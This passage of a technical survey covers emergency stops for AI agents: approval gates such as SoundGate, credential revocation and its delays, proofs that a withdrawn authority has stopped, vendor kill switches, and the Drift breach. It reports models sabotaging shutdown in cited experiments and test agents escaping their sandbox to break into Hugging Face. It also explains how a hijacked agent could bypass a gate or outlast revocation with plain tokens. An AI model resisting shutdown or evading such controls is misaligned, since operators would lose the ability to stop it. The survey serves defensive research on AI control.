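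Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) reviewed the official documentation and code of newer releases in *Airlock*. In LangGraph 1.2.16, a tool call may already have started when somebody cancels the run. Version 0.24.0 of OpenAI's SDK still does not stop synchronous tools. CrewAI 1.15.28 has a hook that can run a check before a tool call, which could serve as an approval gate. They also cite the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, under which the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". They did not rerun the July tests, so their review does not show how the newer versions behave under test.

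### SoundGate: a check outside the runtime

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each effect may go ahead. The developer wraps every tool in about twenty lines of code that ask SoundGate for permission and act only if it answers "release". Each request carries the run's number and a key for the effect, such as "refund for order 5512". SoundGate applies these rules in order:

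1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this effect, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the price-list example, the worker thread would still finish its preparations after the cancellation, but the gate would refuse its request to publish under the first rule. It would refuse the second charge to the customer's card under the second rule, provided both attempts use the same key. If the wrapper generates a new key for each attempt, the gate cannot detect the repeat, and if two different refunds share a key, the gate refuses the second refund.

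During a pause, SoundGate holds only the effects that the developer has marked as needing approval. The rest of the run continues, so the e-mail about the closed account would still go out unless the developer had marked e-mails too. The gate therefore works only if someone has first classified the tools correctly.

In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every failure that it was meant to block on all six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs produced an unapproved effect. In 20 simulated shop episodes with automatic approval, the gate released all 20 changes that the agent requested. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change to episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Saving each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash doesn't erase it, took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds in separate load tests. A person would take far longer than either to decide. If the gate is unreachable,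 the wrapper refuses the effect, so an outage halts the agent's work.

### Complete mediation

All of this depends on complete mediation, which means that every effect passes through the check meant to control it. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the gate never receives that tool's requests and cannot refuse them. Shell commands can also bypass the gate, as they can bypass RAC's log.

Khan offers a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses calls inside third-party libraries. A stronger method uses the Linux kernel to block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error on first use instead of bypassing the gate unnoticed. Changes to shared files need a separate restriction because they don't go over the network. Even with both restrictions, the wrapper must be trusted to do only what the gate permitted,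 since it performs the action itself.

Zhan and colleagues built a system in which the agents never hold the credentials for the devices they control. A gateway outside the agents rechecks each action immediately before performing it. In one test, a planning agent gave a home assistant a schedule with a wrong entry. Blocking the planner's output after the assistant had read it did not help. Each run still produced 13 wrong lamp commands, the same number as with no intervention. When the gateway instead blocked the assistant's actions based on the bad schedule, no wrong commands got through. Cancelling the agent that made a mistake is therefore not enough if another agent has already picked up the mistake.

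An outside control can also act too late. In a stress test with 63 agents, records reached Zhan and colleagues' central controller tens of seconds after the events, and 21 of 22 runs had wrong effects after the alert. SoundGate avoids this delay because no effect runs until SoundGate allows it, but it can refuse a cancelled run only after someone reports the cancellation to it. Neither system can recall an effect it has released.

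### The case for a stop outside the runtime

Khan, an independent researcher working alone, also wrote the proposed remedy, and chose the frameworks to cover different ways of running parallel work, not as a representative sample. The study omits hosted agent services because outsiders cannot instrument them. It proves mathematically that SoundGate's rules have the intended properties, but the proofs apply to a model of its decision logic. Twelve million random operations turned up no difference between that model and the real code, which is good evidence that they match. Neither the proofs nor the comparison can show that a particular company has wrapped all its tools.

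These limits matter less for the central finding, because anyone can run the small test programs and the explanations follow from how Python and JavaScript work. A single clear counterexample is also enough to show that a control does not always stop effects.

Khan argues briefly that the parallel failure is hard to avoid. If a framework runs several actions at once and an approval request pauses only its own branch, there are three possibilities. The other actions wait for the decision, which loses the benefit of running them in parallel; one of them may take effect during the pause; or something outside the step's own schedule must decide whether to allow each effect. A framework could include such a check itself, so the argument does not prove that the check must sit outside the runtime. The frameworks that passed the resumption test show that good built-in designs are possible.

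A check between the tools and the outside world works the same way whichever framework sent the request. A company that relies on built-in controls has to retest each one with each kind of tool after every update, and also depends on a runtime that may have hung.

Even an obedient model that plans two reasonable actions can cause an effect that its operator has just forbidden when the stop reaches one part of the runtime and the effect comes from another. A hijacked agent increases the risk because it may look for a route around the gate.

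Many outside systems already check a credential with every request, so revoking that credential could stop an agent without any wrapper. Revocation may not stop work that those systems have accepted.

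## Theory and tests: what revoking an agent's identity stops

Whether revoking a credential stops an agent's changes depends on how soon each system refuses the credential and on what work the agent has already handed over.

### Six criteria for an emergency stop

An emergency stop for an agent should meet six criteria:

1. It works without the agent's cooperation.
2. It takes effect within a known time.
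3. It covers every path by which the agent can cause an effect.
4. It leaves other agents working.
5. It needs no new deployment.
6. It leaves the outside systems in a tolerable state.

Agents can resist a legitimate order to stop or obey an illegitimate one. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and the rate was about 16% in a test with more realistic ones. Another agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez points out that revoking the credential of the software that carries out the model's requests works whatever the model outputs. It also means the agent doesn't decide who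 may order the stop.

With a time limit on revocation, the operator knows when to try something else. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems with many agents, sets a declared limit for each revocation and calls in people if it takes longer.

Coverage is harder to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face shut the attackers out before it knew who they were, and OpenAI took another four days to identify them as its own agents. Hugging Face needed no help from the agents or OpenAI, but its defences protected only its own systems.

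A tolerable state is the least defined of the six. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully covered what must be preserved or when operation may resume. If an agent has switched off a shop's old payment system but not yet started the new one, stopping it then leaves the shop unable to take payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility and makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects when necessary.

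Revoking an agent's identity requires no cooperation from the agent and no redeployment, as long as the agent doesn't control the issuer of its credentials or the systems that check them. How quickly revocation takes effect and how much it covers vary much more.

### Token checks and the delay after revocation

Suppose an administrator revokes the duplicate-removing agent's identity at 11:00, while the agent is making two database writes a second. The damage it can still do depends on a simple product:

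further writes = writes per second × seconds until the database refuses

In the fastest arrangement for everyday use, the database checks the agent's token without contacting the issuer. The token carries an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature, both of which the database can verify itself, so the agent can keep working even while the issuer is down. However, revoking the token changes nothing in it, so the database keeps accepting it until it expires. At two writes per second, a token with 60 minutes left permits 7,200 more writes, and one with 5 minutes left permits 600. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, call revocation of a token that services check purely offline "extremely hard or even impossible".

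The database can instead check with the issuer at every request. If the issuer takes 2 seconds to update the records behind these checks, the agent makes only 4 more writes. But every write waits for a reply over the network, and when the issuer is unreachable, the database must either refuse all agents or accept tokens it cannot check. Subramanian and Sengupta consider these drawbacks acceptable in most cases. In their example, a user authorises an agent called Atlas to plan a holiday, and Atlas delegates to other agents that book flights, hotels and restaurants. As an emergency stop, the user revokes Atlas's authority. The booking services then refuse the other agents too, because they trace the chain of grants back and find that the first was revoked. A service that checked only the latest grant would miss the revocation.

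With pushed notices, the issuer sends a message to each system when it revokes a credential. Between notices the systems check tokens locally, so they stay fast and keep working if the issuer fails. If the notice arrives after 10 seconds, the agent makes 20 more writes. If the notice gets lost, the token keeps working until it expires.

A lease is a permission that ends after a few minutes unless the issuer renews it. The issuer revokes it by not renewing it, so no notice has to reach the database. The delay can still be longer than the lease, because the issuer may grant one last renewal before the revocation order arrives. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a proposal for withdrawing authority from some agents without disabling others, give a formula for the operations that an outdated permission may allow:

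further operations = *v* × (*L* + *d*)

Here *v* is the number of operations per second, *L* is how long the permission (the lease) lasts and *d* is how long the revocation takes to arrive. At 2 writes per second, with a 5-minute lease and a 10-second delay, the agent could make up to 2 × (300 + 10) = 620 more writes. Leases also need accurate clocks, and an issuer outage longer than the lease stops every agent.

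| How the database checks | Further writes in the example | If the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|
| Locally, 60 minutes left | 7,200 | Agents keep working until their tokens expire |
| Locally, 5 minutes left | 600 | Agents keep working until their tokens expire |
| With the issuer at each request, 2-second delay | 4 | The database refuses all agents or accepts unchecked tokens |
| Pushed notice after 10 seconds | 20, or as many as a local check allows if the notice is lost | Agents keep working, but no new revocations arrive |
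| 5-minute lease, 10-second delay | Up to 620 | All agents stop when their leases end |

These methods can be combined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. The administrator then has one fixed entry to disable, and any credential already issued soon expires.

The figures in the table exclude work that the database accepted before 11:00. Suppose the agent submitted a job at 10:59 to delete 5,000 records. If the database checked the token only when it accepted the job, the deletions may continue after revocation under any of these methods.

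### From the order to the last refusing system

A pushed revocation passes through several programs, and the administrator may see it marked as delivered before any gateway has refused the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the route into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sending program puts a signed notice in its queue.
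- **C2:** A receiving service acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiving service verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway responsible for the agent saves the refusal and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** No forbidden effect gets through any of these gateways during a stated observation period.

They count the revocation as complete only when C0 holds and C4 and C5 hold for every gateway. The stages in between are evidence of progress, but not proof that the agent has stopped. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway refuses the agent in one and a gateway never receives the notice in the other. A rule based only on those records can't distinguish between the two.

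The researchers produced this failure on real machines. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocations to two receiving services, each responsible for four gateways. A firewall rule stopped one service from forwarding notices to its gateways but left every other connection open. That service still acknowledged and stored each notice, so the failure was not visible from Keycloak. Its four gateways kept accepting the revoked authority, and 112 of 225 test calls created a file or a database row. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built sets of 16 machines. No call succeeded when the notices went through normally, or after the researchers removed the block.

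The experiment shows that an acknowledgement can be genuine while half the gateways remain open. 49.78% of calls succeeded because half the gateways were assigned to the blocked service, so this figure doesn't measure how often notices get stuck in practice.

A test with a working agent, which could change its plan after each reply, had a similar result. After a complete revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation notices stopped at the receiving services, the agent made 344 calls, which the gateways all allowed and which caused 145 changes. The test used only one model and ten tasks, and the agent rarely completed them correctly, but it could still change files and databases after its authority was revoked.

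Receipts from all the gateways are not sufficient either, because a change may have got through before the last receipt arrived. Evidence for C5 therefore has to come from the files and databases themselves. The researchers compared three rules on eight prepared cases. Declaring completion at C3 was wrong in seven cases and at C4 in five, while the full rule made no errors. The researchers designed both the cases and the full rule, so these numbers illustrate the difference between the rules but do not measure everyday error rates.

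A second delivery route may not repair a lost notice. Keycloak also lets receiving services fetch notices themselves, but the blocked service had already acknowledged its notice, so Keycloak no longer held it as pending. A missing receipt from the gateway therefore has to trigger the repair. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of deliveries suppressed, pushing notices and repairing lost ones through a separate route allowed about 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways periodically read a log. At 50% suppression, repair still kept outdated calls low but needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.

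Even a complete revocation covers only the listed gateways, calls and observation period. If an employee connected the agent to a system through an unregistered gateway, the revocation can be recorded as complete while that gateway remains open, so the company needs a full list of gateways before an emergency.

### Work that outlives the credential

Even if every gateway refuses the agent, some of its work may no longer need the agent's credential. Four kinds of leftover work are common:

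- **Derived credentials:** The agent used its token to obtain a separate storage key. The storage service checks only the key, which stays valid.
- **Queued jobs:** A queue checked the agent's credential when the job arrived. The program that later runs the job uses its own identity.
- **Scheduled tasks:** The agent set up a task to run every night under the server's account.
- **Reservations:** A supplier checked the agent's authority when it made the reservation, and will complete the purchase without checking again.

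*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking a credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Preventing the request's effect requires coordination with the service carrying it out. Until the outcome is known, the operator should keep a record of the request and the authority behind it. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an authority has ended only when it can produce no new authorisations and no existing one can still lead to a forbidden effect. In its study of Kafka, software that stores and passes messages between programs, a proof of closure could be correct without covering the point at which Kafka saves the message. The path closed once the system blocked new uses of the revoked authority and waited for earlier work in progress to finish.

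To cover delegated work, the AOS design marks every delegation below the revoked one as invalid and notifies the runtimes involved. Each runtime then stops new work, handles work in progress according to its possible side effects, and reports any agents it cannot reach. This order is sensible, but a hung or hijacked runtime may not carry out any of these steps.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample to the assumption that a few successful stop signals are enough. In a concrete version, two departments share a purchasing program. An agent working for department A reserves 50 laptops at a supplier and places an order in the program's queue. Someone then stops the agent. The runtime confirms the cancellation, the issuer revokes the agent's token, and the agent's process exits. Half an hour later, the purchasing program takes the order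 from the queue and buys the laptops.

All three stop signals were true, but the purchase went through because the queue had already accepted the order and none of the signals covered the queue. Disabling the purchasing program would prevent the purchase, but it would also block department B's legitimate orders. Leaving it enabled would be unsafe because it would retain department A's withdrawn authority.

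### Proving that a withdrawn authority has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol to establish "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of authority, here department A's permission to buy equipment. Quiescence means that this grant can cause no further effects, although programs may keep working under other grants.

Each grant of authority has a version number, and the first step is for the issuer to permanently retire the current version, say 7. After that, nobody can create or extend a permission under version 7, but this step alone does not stop orders that are already authorised.

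In the second step, each receiving system installs a fence that refuses later effects under version 7. The fences can't all go up at the same moment, so an order may slip through:

- 11:00:00: The issuer retires version 7.
- 11:00:03: The supplier, which has no fence yet, accepts the order for 50 laptops.
- 11:00:05: The supplier's fence goes up.
- 11:00:06: A second order under version 7 arrives, and the supplier refuses it.

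The supplier must issue a receipt for the first order, showing that it accepted the order before the fence and that the order cannot lead to further orders. The laptop purchase still stands, and Zhu and Wang treat cancelling it as separate work that needs its own authority.

The third step accounts for work in transit. Suppose the purchasing program reports an empty queue just after sending an order, and the supplier reports no open orders just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but an order is still on its way. The protocol therefore gives each transfer a unique number and lists all transfers under version 7 at the moment of retirement. Let *S* be the transfers that systems report sending, *F* the list from the moment of retirement, and *D* the transfers with a final outcome. The account is complete only if:

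*S* = *F* = *D*

Each transfer must end in exactly one of three ways: the receiving system accepts and accounts for it, the fence refuses it, or it expires. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one missing order and one duplicate would cancel out.

A separate program then examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** Every listed system has its fence, and all the work under the retired version is accounted for.
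- **Not quiescent:** The evidence shows something still active, such as an open reservation.
- **Indeterminate:** Nothing is known to be active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

Waiting is never enough to change a verdict from "indeterminate" to "quiescent". Suppose a supplier offers neither a list of open orders nor a fence. An outsider would observe the same thing whether the supplier had no orders left or had one due to run tomorrow. Zhu and Wang prove that any method that always decides between the two from those observations must sometimes be wrong. An "indeterminate" verdict is still useful because an operator can use it to identify which system needs attention.

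The protocol also covers the shared purchasing program. If department B's grant alone would authorise an order, the program can switch the order to that grant after a new authorisation decision, provided the order stays the same and gains no wider effect. If the order needed approval from both departments, it cannot continue once A's approval is withdrawn.

These guarantees depend on a complete list of receiving systems and on fences that work. The protocol also sets no fixed time limit, so the verdict may remain "indeterminate" forever if a supplier stays unreachable. The protocol therefore meets the coverage criterion more convincingly than the time criterion. A company would need a fallback for unreachable suppliers, such as asking the bank to block payments to them.

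### Tests of the fence

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases and obtained the registered outcome in all of them. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an effect before anyone tried to stop it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but still attempted the effect.

| What the researchers did | Runs | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the authority without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
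| Retired the authority and installed the fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Restarted the system after installing the fence | 1 | Refused |
| Used a process that had opened the records before the retirement | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the same kind of effect in each of the first three arrangements, so the difference comes from the fence and not from timing. In other cases, which tested the verdicts, the result was "indeterminate" when a fence or evidence from a system was missing, and "not quiescent" when there was known unfinished work. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases. It also rejected 44 altered records in which the researchers had changed the events and recalculated the checksums to match.

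This test suite is small and uses no real providers. The worker was a real process, but the "effects" were entries in a local file, and the tests made no network requests or payments. Zhu and Wang analysed token revocation and process exit in theory but did not run them as comparisons. The results show that a program can carry out the protocol's logic, including after a restart. They give little evidence of how long a shutdown would take across a bank, a cloud company and a dozen suppliers, or whether those companies would install the fences.

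### Revoking too much

An operator in a hurry may revoke everything that descends from a faulty agent. This can disable healthy agents that also get authority from another source, as the two departments' purchasing program does. VERA addresses this problem.

Suppose a purchasing agent and an accounts agent each authorise an invoice checker, which authorises an archive agent. The purchasing agent's delegation is then withdrawn. A cascade, which revokes everything below a withdrawn delegation, would disable the checker and the archive agent, and the accounts department could no longer check its invoices. Under VERA's rule, both agents keep working because the accounts agent's delegation still supports them.

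To apply the rule, treat the agents and delegations as a graph *G*, in which arrows run from each source of authority to the agents it authorises. Let reach(*G*) be the agents that somebody can reach from an original source by following valid arrows. After withdrawing a delegation *e*, the agents that lose their authority are:

lost(*e*) = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

An agent therefore loses its authority only if every route to it used the withdrawn delegation. Liu and colleagues assume that one valid route is enough. A company policy that requires approval from both departments would need a different rule.

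The same graph also shows when a revocation removes too little. If the checker loses its only source of authority, the archive agent should lose its authority too. But if another company runs the archive agent, a cascade limited to the first company's records would not revoke that authority.

The effects of withdrawing several delegations at once must be calculated together. If both departments withdraw their delegations to the checker, calculating each withdrawal separately shows no agent losing all authority, because each calculation assumes the other delegation remains. Removing both from the graph shows that the checker and the archive agent lose all authority. In 39,991 simulated batches on random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one such agent about 21% of the time. An administrator who revokes many permissions in an emergency could easily make this mistake.

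The researchers tested VERA on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph agent workflows, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input with 20 runs each. In each of 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another source of authority, VERA kept the agent working, while the cascade disabled it. Revocation limited to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed an organisational boundary.

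VERA's perfect score follows from the definition of a correct answer, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule properly. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 combinations contained an agent with authority from several sources, although the researchers chose the workflows themselves. They also found steps with several predecessors in 31 of 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications. Those graphs show the order of work rather than grants of authority, but they suggest that a simple tree is often a poor model.

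If somebody has hijacked the invoice checker, withdrawing only the purchasing agent's delegation would leave the checker working for accounts. Liu and colleagues recommend revoking a whole agent if, for example, its key has been stolen. An emergency stop should therefore revoke the faulty agent's own identity and use VERA's rule to decide what happens to the agents below it. The archive agent could continue if it had another source of authority, but jobs it had accepted from the hijacked checker would still need to be stopped or authorised again.

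## Deployed identity systems: how fast and how far revocation reaches

Several companies sell identity software with a "kill switch" that usually stops an agent from obtaining new tokens. The products differ in how they handle tokens the agent already holds.

### What an administrator's click changes

Okta, whose software manages logins for other companies, requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them, so a complete stop takes four steps. Nothing triggers the shutdown automatically yet, though Okta plans to add this. Until then, it tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure. The delay therefore includes the time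 someone takes to read the alert and complete the steps.

GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a developer toolkit that can suspend an agent or revoke it permanently. Both commands only block new delegations. Receiving systems check the toolkit's tokens locally, so tokens already issued remain valid until they expire. Revoking an agent therefore stops it no sooner than suspending it does, and GDP Labs recommends suspending first, investigating, and revoking only if the investigation confirms the suspicion. It also recommends short token lifetimes.

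Agent Builder, from the search software maker Elastic, lets outside AI applications use a company's tools. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, an administrator can revoke either one user's connection or the whole client, which is the registered application with all its connections. When the administrator revokes the client, its tokens stop working the next time Elastic validates them. Revoking a single connection is weaker because the user can reconnect by authorising the application again.

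Entra, Microsoft's identity service, offers the widest choice of which agents to disable. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to disable a single agent or a blueprint, which is the template for all agents of one kind. An administrator can also set a policy that blocks every agent identity in the tenant, the customer's own part of Entra. Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for North America, South America and start-ups, all created from one blueprint. Disabling that blueprint disables every sales assistant without affecting other agents. These controls stop agents from receiving new tokens but do not deal with tokens already issued.

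### Refusing a token that has not expired

An Entra access token lasts one hour by default, according to Microsoft. The receiving service checks it locally. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which presents tests by the security company ERNW, warns that an access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. At the earlier example's rate of two writes per second, that allows up to 10,800 more writes.

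Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, but found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It also decided against having every service ask Entra about every request, because of the cost. Its solution is continuous access evaluation (CAE), a form of pushed notice:

1. The client software asks Entra for a token and declares that it can handle the refusal of an unexpired one.
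2. Entra issues a token marked for CAE.
3. An administrator disables the account, and Entra notifies the service.
4. The client presents its token. The service finds the notice and refuses.
5. The client goes back to Entra for a new token, and Entra refuses too.

ERNW measured how long this takes with user accounts, repeating each test three times and checking every ten seconds. SharePoint Online and Teams rejected most tokens within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to 5 minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked the user's tokens. Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access most Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three repetitions are enough to show that the delay varies but too few to establish the longest possible delay.

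Coverage is a bigger weakness than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of those services supported CAE. Azure Resource Manager, Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault showed no sign of support. An agent could use them to delete servers, files or encryption keys, so they are among the services where fast revocation matters most. Other companies have no public way to add CAE to their own services. The one indirect route protects the token used to reach Microsoft's network security product, so it only helps customers who use that product.

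Even when a service supports CAE, the client can request either a CAE token or a plain access token each time. ERNW saw Microsoft's own applications regularly request plain ones. How quickly revocation takes effect therefore depends partly on the agent's software. A hijacked agent with a valid refresh token could request a plain access token shortly before the administrator acts, and might be able to use it until it expires. However, Fabian Bader found in earlier tests that Microsoft Graph sometimes refused plain tokens too after an administrator disabled the account.

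CAE tokens can also last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on notices instead of expiry to end them. If no notice arrives, a revoked token can keep working for longer than a standard one would. Only 7 of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens, and a customer can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency.

Support for programs is narrower still. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph. It covers service principals, the identities that represent applications in Entra, but only when the customer's own business applications use them. It does not cover managed identities, a special form of service principal used by services such as Azure Automation. Entra builds its agent identities on service principals, so these limits are probably a better guide for agents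 than the timings for user accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks a service principal as compromised, which triggers CAE. The command cuts off access quickly only if the application's tokens carry the CAE marker, and a separate policy is needed to keep the application from signing in again.

AWS works differently because it applies the current permissions to credentials it has already issued. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a session. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* confirms that changing a role's policy affects every temporary credential for that role. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes the "Revoke active sessions" button, which attaches a policy that denies everything to sessions opened before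 a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that open while the policy is still spreading through its systems.

An operator could easily overlook that anyone who opens a session after those 30 seconds gets normal access, including the faulty agent if it is still allowed to take on the role. To keep the agent out, an administrator must also remove its permission to use the role, or deny the role all access without a cut-off time. The button also has no effect on long-term keys, because requests signed with them carry no issue time for the policy to compare.

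Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* says that a change to an access policy typically takes 2 minutes to spread but may take 7 minutes or longer. Removing an account from a group typically takes several minutes but can take hours or longer, and removal is generally slower than addition. So although group-based permissions are convenient for managing hundreds of agents, removing an agent from its group is a poor way to stop it in an emergency. The same is true in Entra, where a change of group membership can take up to a day.

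The first table gives the providers' documented figures.

| Action | Documented delay | Sessions already open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra: disable a user, with CAE | Near real time, up to 15 minutes | The service refuses them | Microsoft |
| Entra: disable a user, without CAE | Until the token expires, by default 1 hour | Keep working until then | Microsoft |
| Entra: disable a service principal, with CAE | "Instant" | Microsoft Graph refuses them | Microsoft |
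| Entra: change a group's members | Up to 1 day | Old permissions may last until then | Microsoft |
| AWS: revoke a role's active sessions | Allowance of about 30 seconds | AWS refuses them, but new ones work | AWS |
| Google Cloud: change a policy | Typically 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer | Old permissions may last until then | Google Cloud |
| Google Cloud: remove a group member | Typically several minutes, possibly hours or longer | Old permissions may last until then | Google Cloud |
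| Okta: disable all three parts | None stated | Work until expiry unless revoked | Okta |
| GDP Labs: suspend or revoke | Immediate for new delegations | Work until expiry | GDP Labs |
| Elastic: revoke a client | Next validation | Elastic refuses them | Elastic |

Independent measurements are scarcer. Besides ERNW's tests, there is Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, which reports a blogger's few runs from February 2026 and takes its AWS figure from the security company OffensAI.

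| Action | How long existing access kept working | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Entra: events affecting a user, at SharePoint Online and Teams | Mostly 10–40 seconds | Insinuator |
| Entra: the same events, at Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes | Insinuator |
| Entra: the same events, at Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes | Insinuator |
| Entra: disable a user | About 9 and 14 seconds in two runs | Kabinet |
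| AWS: deny a user everything | About 4 seconds | Kabinet |
| Google Cloud: disable a service account | About 5 seconds | Kabinet |

The measured delays are mostly much shorter than the documented limits, as expected, since a few tests under ordinary conditions will seldom hit the worst case. *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating*, a notice from Terra, a research platform that runs on Google Cloud, mentions waits of a few minutes to a few hours in rare cases. Those waits were for new permissions rather than withdrawn ones, but they are still a reason not to base an emergency plan on a 5-second delay. A company could plan around the documented limit and time its own agents' revocation in a rehearsal.

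### Whether the stop needs new code

Pressing any of these buttons requires no new code or new version of the agent, but the result depends on three things that must be set up beforehand.

The agent needs its own identity. Microsoft notes that agents made in earlier versions of its products Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may have only an ordinary application identity. An administrator can still disable such an application, but the policy that blocks all agent identities would presumably miss it.

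The agent's credentials should also be short-lived, to limit its access at any receiving system that misses the revocation.

Finally, each receiving system must check for revocation. In Entra, an application gets CAE only if its developer has written it to request CAE tokens. A company can still disable an agent that uses plain tokens without redeploying it, but the agent's token may work for another hour. Avoiding this delay requires a code change before the emergency. The company can check in advance whether its agent needs that change, because Entra's sign-in logs show which sign-ins used CAE tokens.

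Restoring access can take more work than revoking it. After an administrator revokes a client in Elastic, the company has to create a new one and distribute its credentials to users. GDP Labs' permanent revocation cannot be reversed. Entra lets an administrator re-enable a user who was disabled by mistake, but Microsoft says SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account again, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40. An operator who knows this may hesitate to revoke access, which is an argument for preferring the reversible options.

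### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Suppose the duplicate-removing agent uses the same AWS role as an invoice agent and four employees. An administrator who revokes the role's sessions cuts off all six, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. All six can then open new sessions. Closing the role to new sessions would keep out the faulty agent but also the other five, so someone has to create separate roles during the emergency.

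An agent that borrows a person's login causes a similar problem. Until August 2026, GitHub's emergency controls for companies applied to all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced that administrators can now choose which type to revoke. They can, for example, delete an employee's personal access tokens but leave her SSH keys. This lets them cut off the agent without revoking the credentials she uses herself, but only if she and the agent use different types.

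An agent can also keep a user's access after that user leaves the company. Elastic warns that removing a user from a company's identity provider, the system that manages its logins, does not revoke that user's connections. So an agent could still be working under an employee's authority a month after she left and lost her e-mail account.

In the PocketOS incident, the agent used a token it had found on the user's machine, so disabling any identity of its own would not have stopped the deletion. The operator has to know which credentials the agent can reach, including those nobody meant to give it.

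Separate agent identities may still depend on a shared credential. Entra's blueprints let an administrator stop a whole group of agents at once, but Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) points out that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach all of its agent identities, in every customer's tenant. Disabling one misused agent would leave the attacker with access to the rest, so the right response is to disable the blueprint. Entra Diff, an unofficial record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a "Disable in all tenants" option for blueprints that several customers use.

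### Salesloft Drift: revocation across 700 companies

All these controls depend on one organisation managing the identities. An agent that works for many companies may hold separate permissions at each, and the companies may have no shared system for withdrawing them.

Salesloft's Drift is an AI agent that chats with potential customers on companies' websites. Each company that used it gave it tokens for the company's Salesforce account, which stores customer data. In August 2025, attackers obtained these tokens and copied data from more than 700 organisations. The agent itself had not gone wrong, but revocation would have faced the same obstacles if it had.

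Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, gives the following dates. Kundan Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for this problem.

- **8 to 17 August:** The attackers copy data. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which Kolhe quotes, puts the end at 18 August or later.
- **20 August:** Drift revokes its credentials.
- **23 August:** Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, receives notice.

Each organisation checked the tokens on its own and found them valid. None had a standard way to learn that another had seen something suspicious. Kolhe concludes that the problem was "not a latency problem but a missing protocol", and wants identity providers to share warnings in real time so that revocation in one place takes effect everywhere.

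The dates support this only in part, because late detection did at least as much harm as slow revocation. According to Kolhe, the copying had ended three days before Drift revoked anything, so an instant signal to all 700 companies on 20 August would have come too late to prevent it. Shared warnings would have helped most if one company had noticed the theft in the first few days and been able to alert the others.

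The three days between the revocation and Cloudflare's notice also mattered because the data taken from Cloudflare included 104 API tokens. Revoking Drift's access did not cancel those tokens, and Cloudflare could not start cancelling them until it knew they were exposed.

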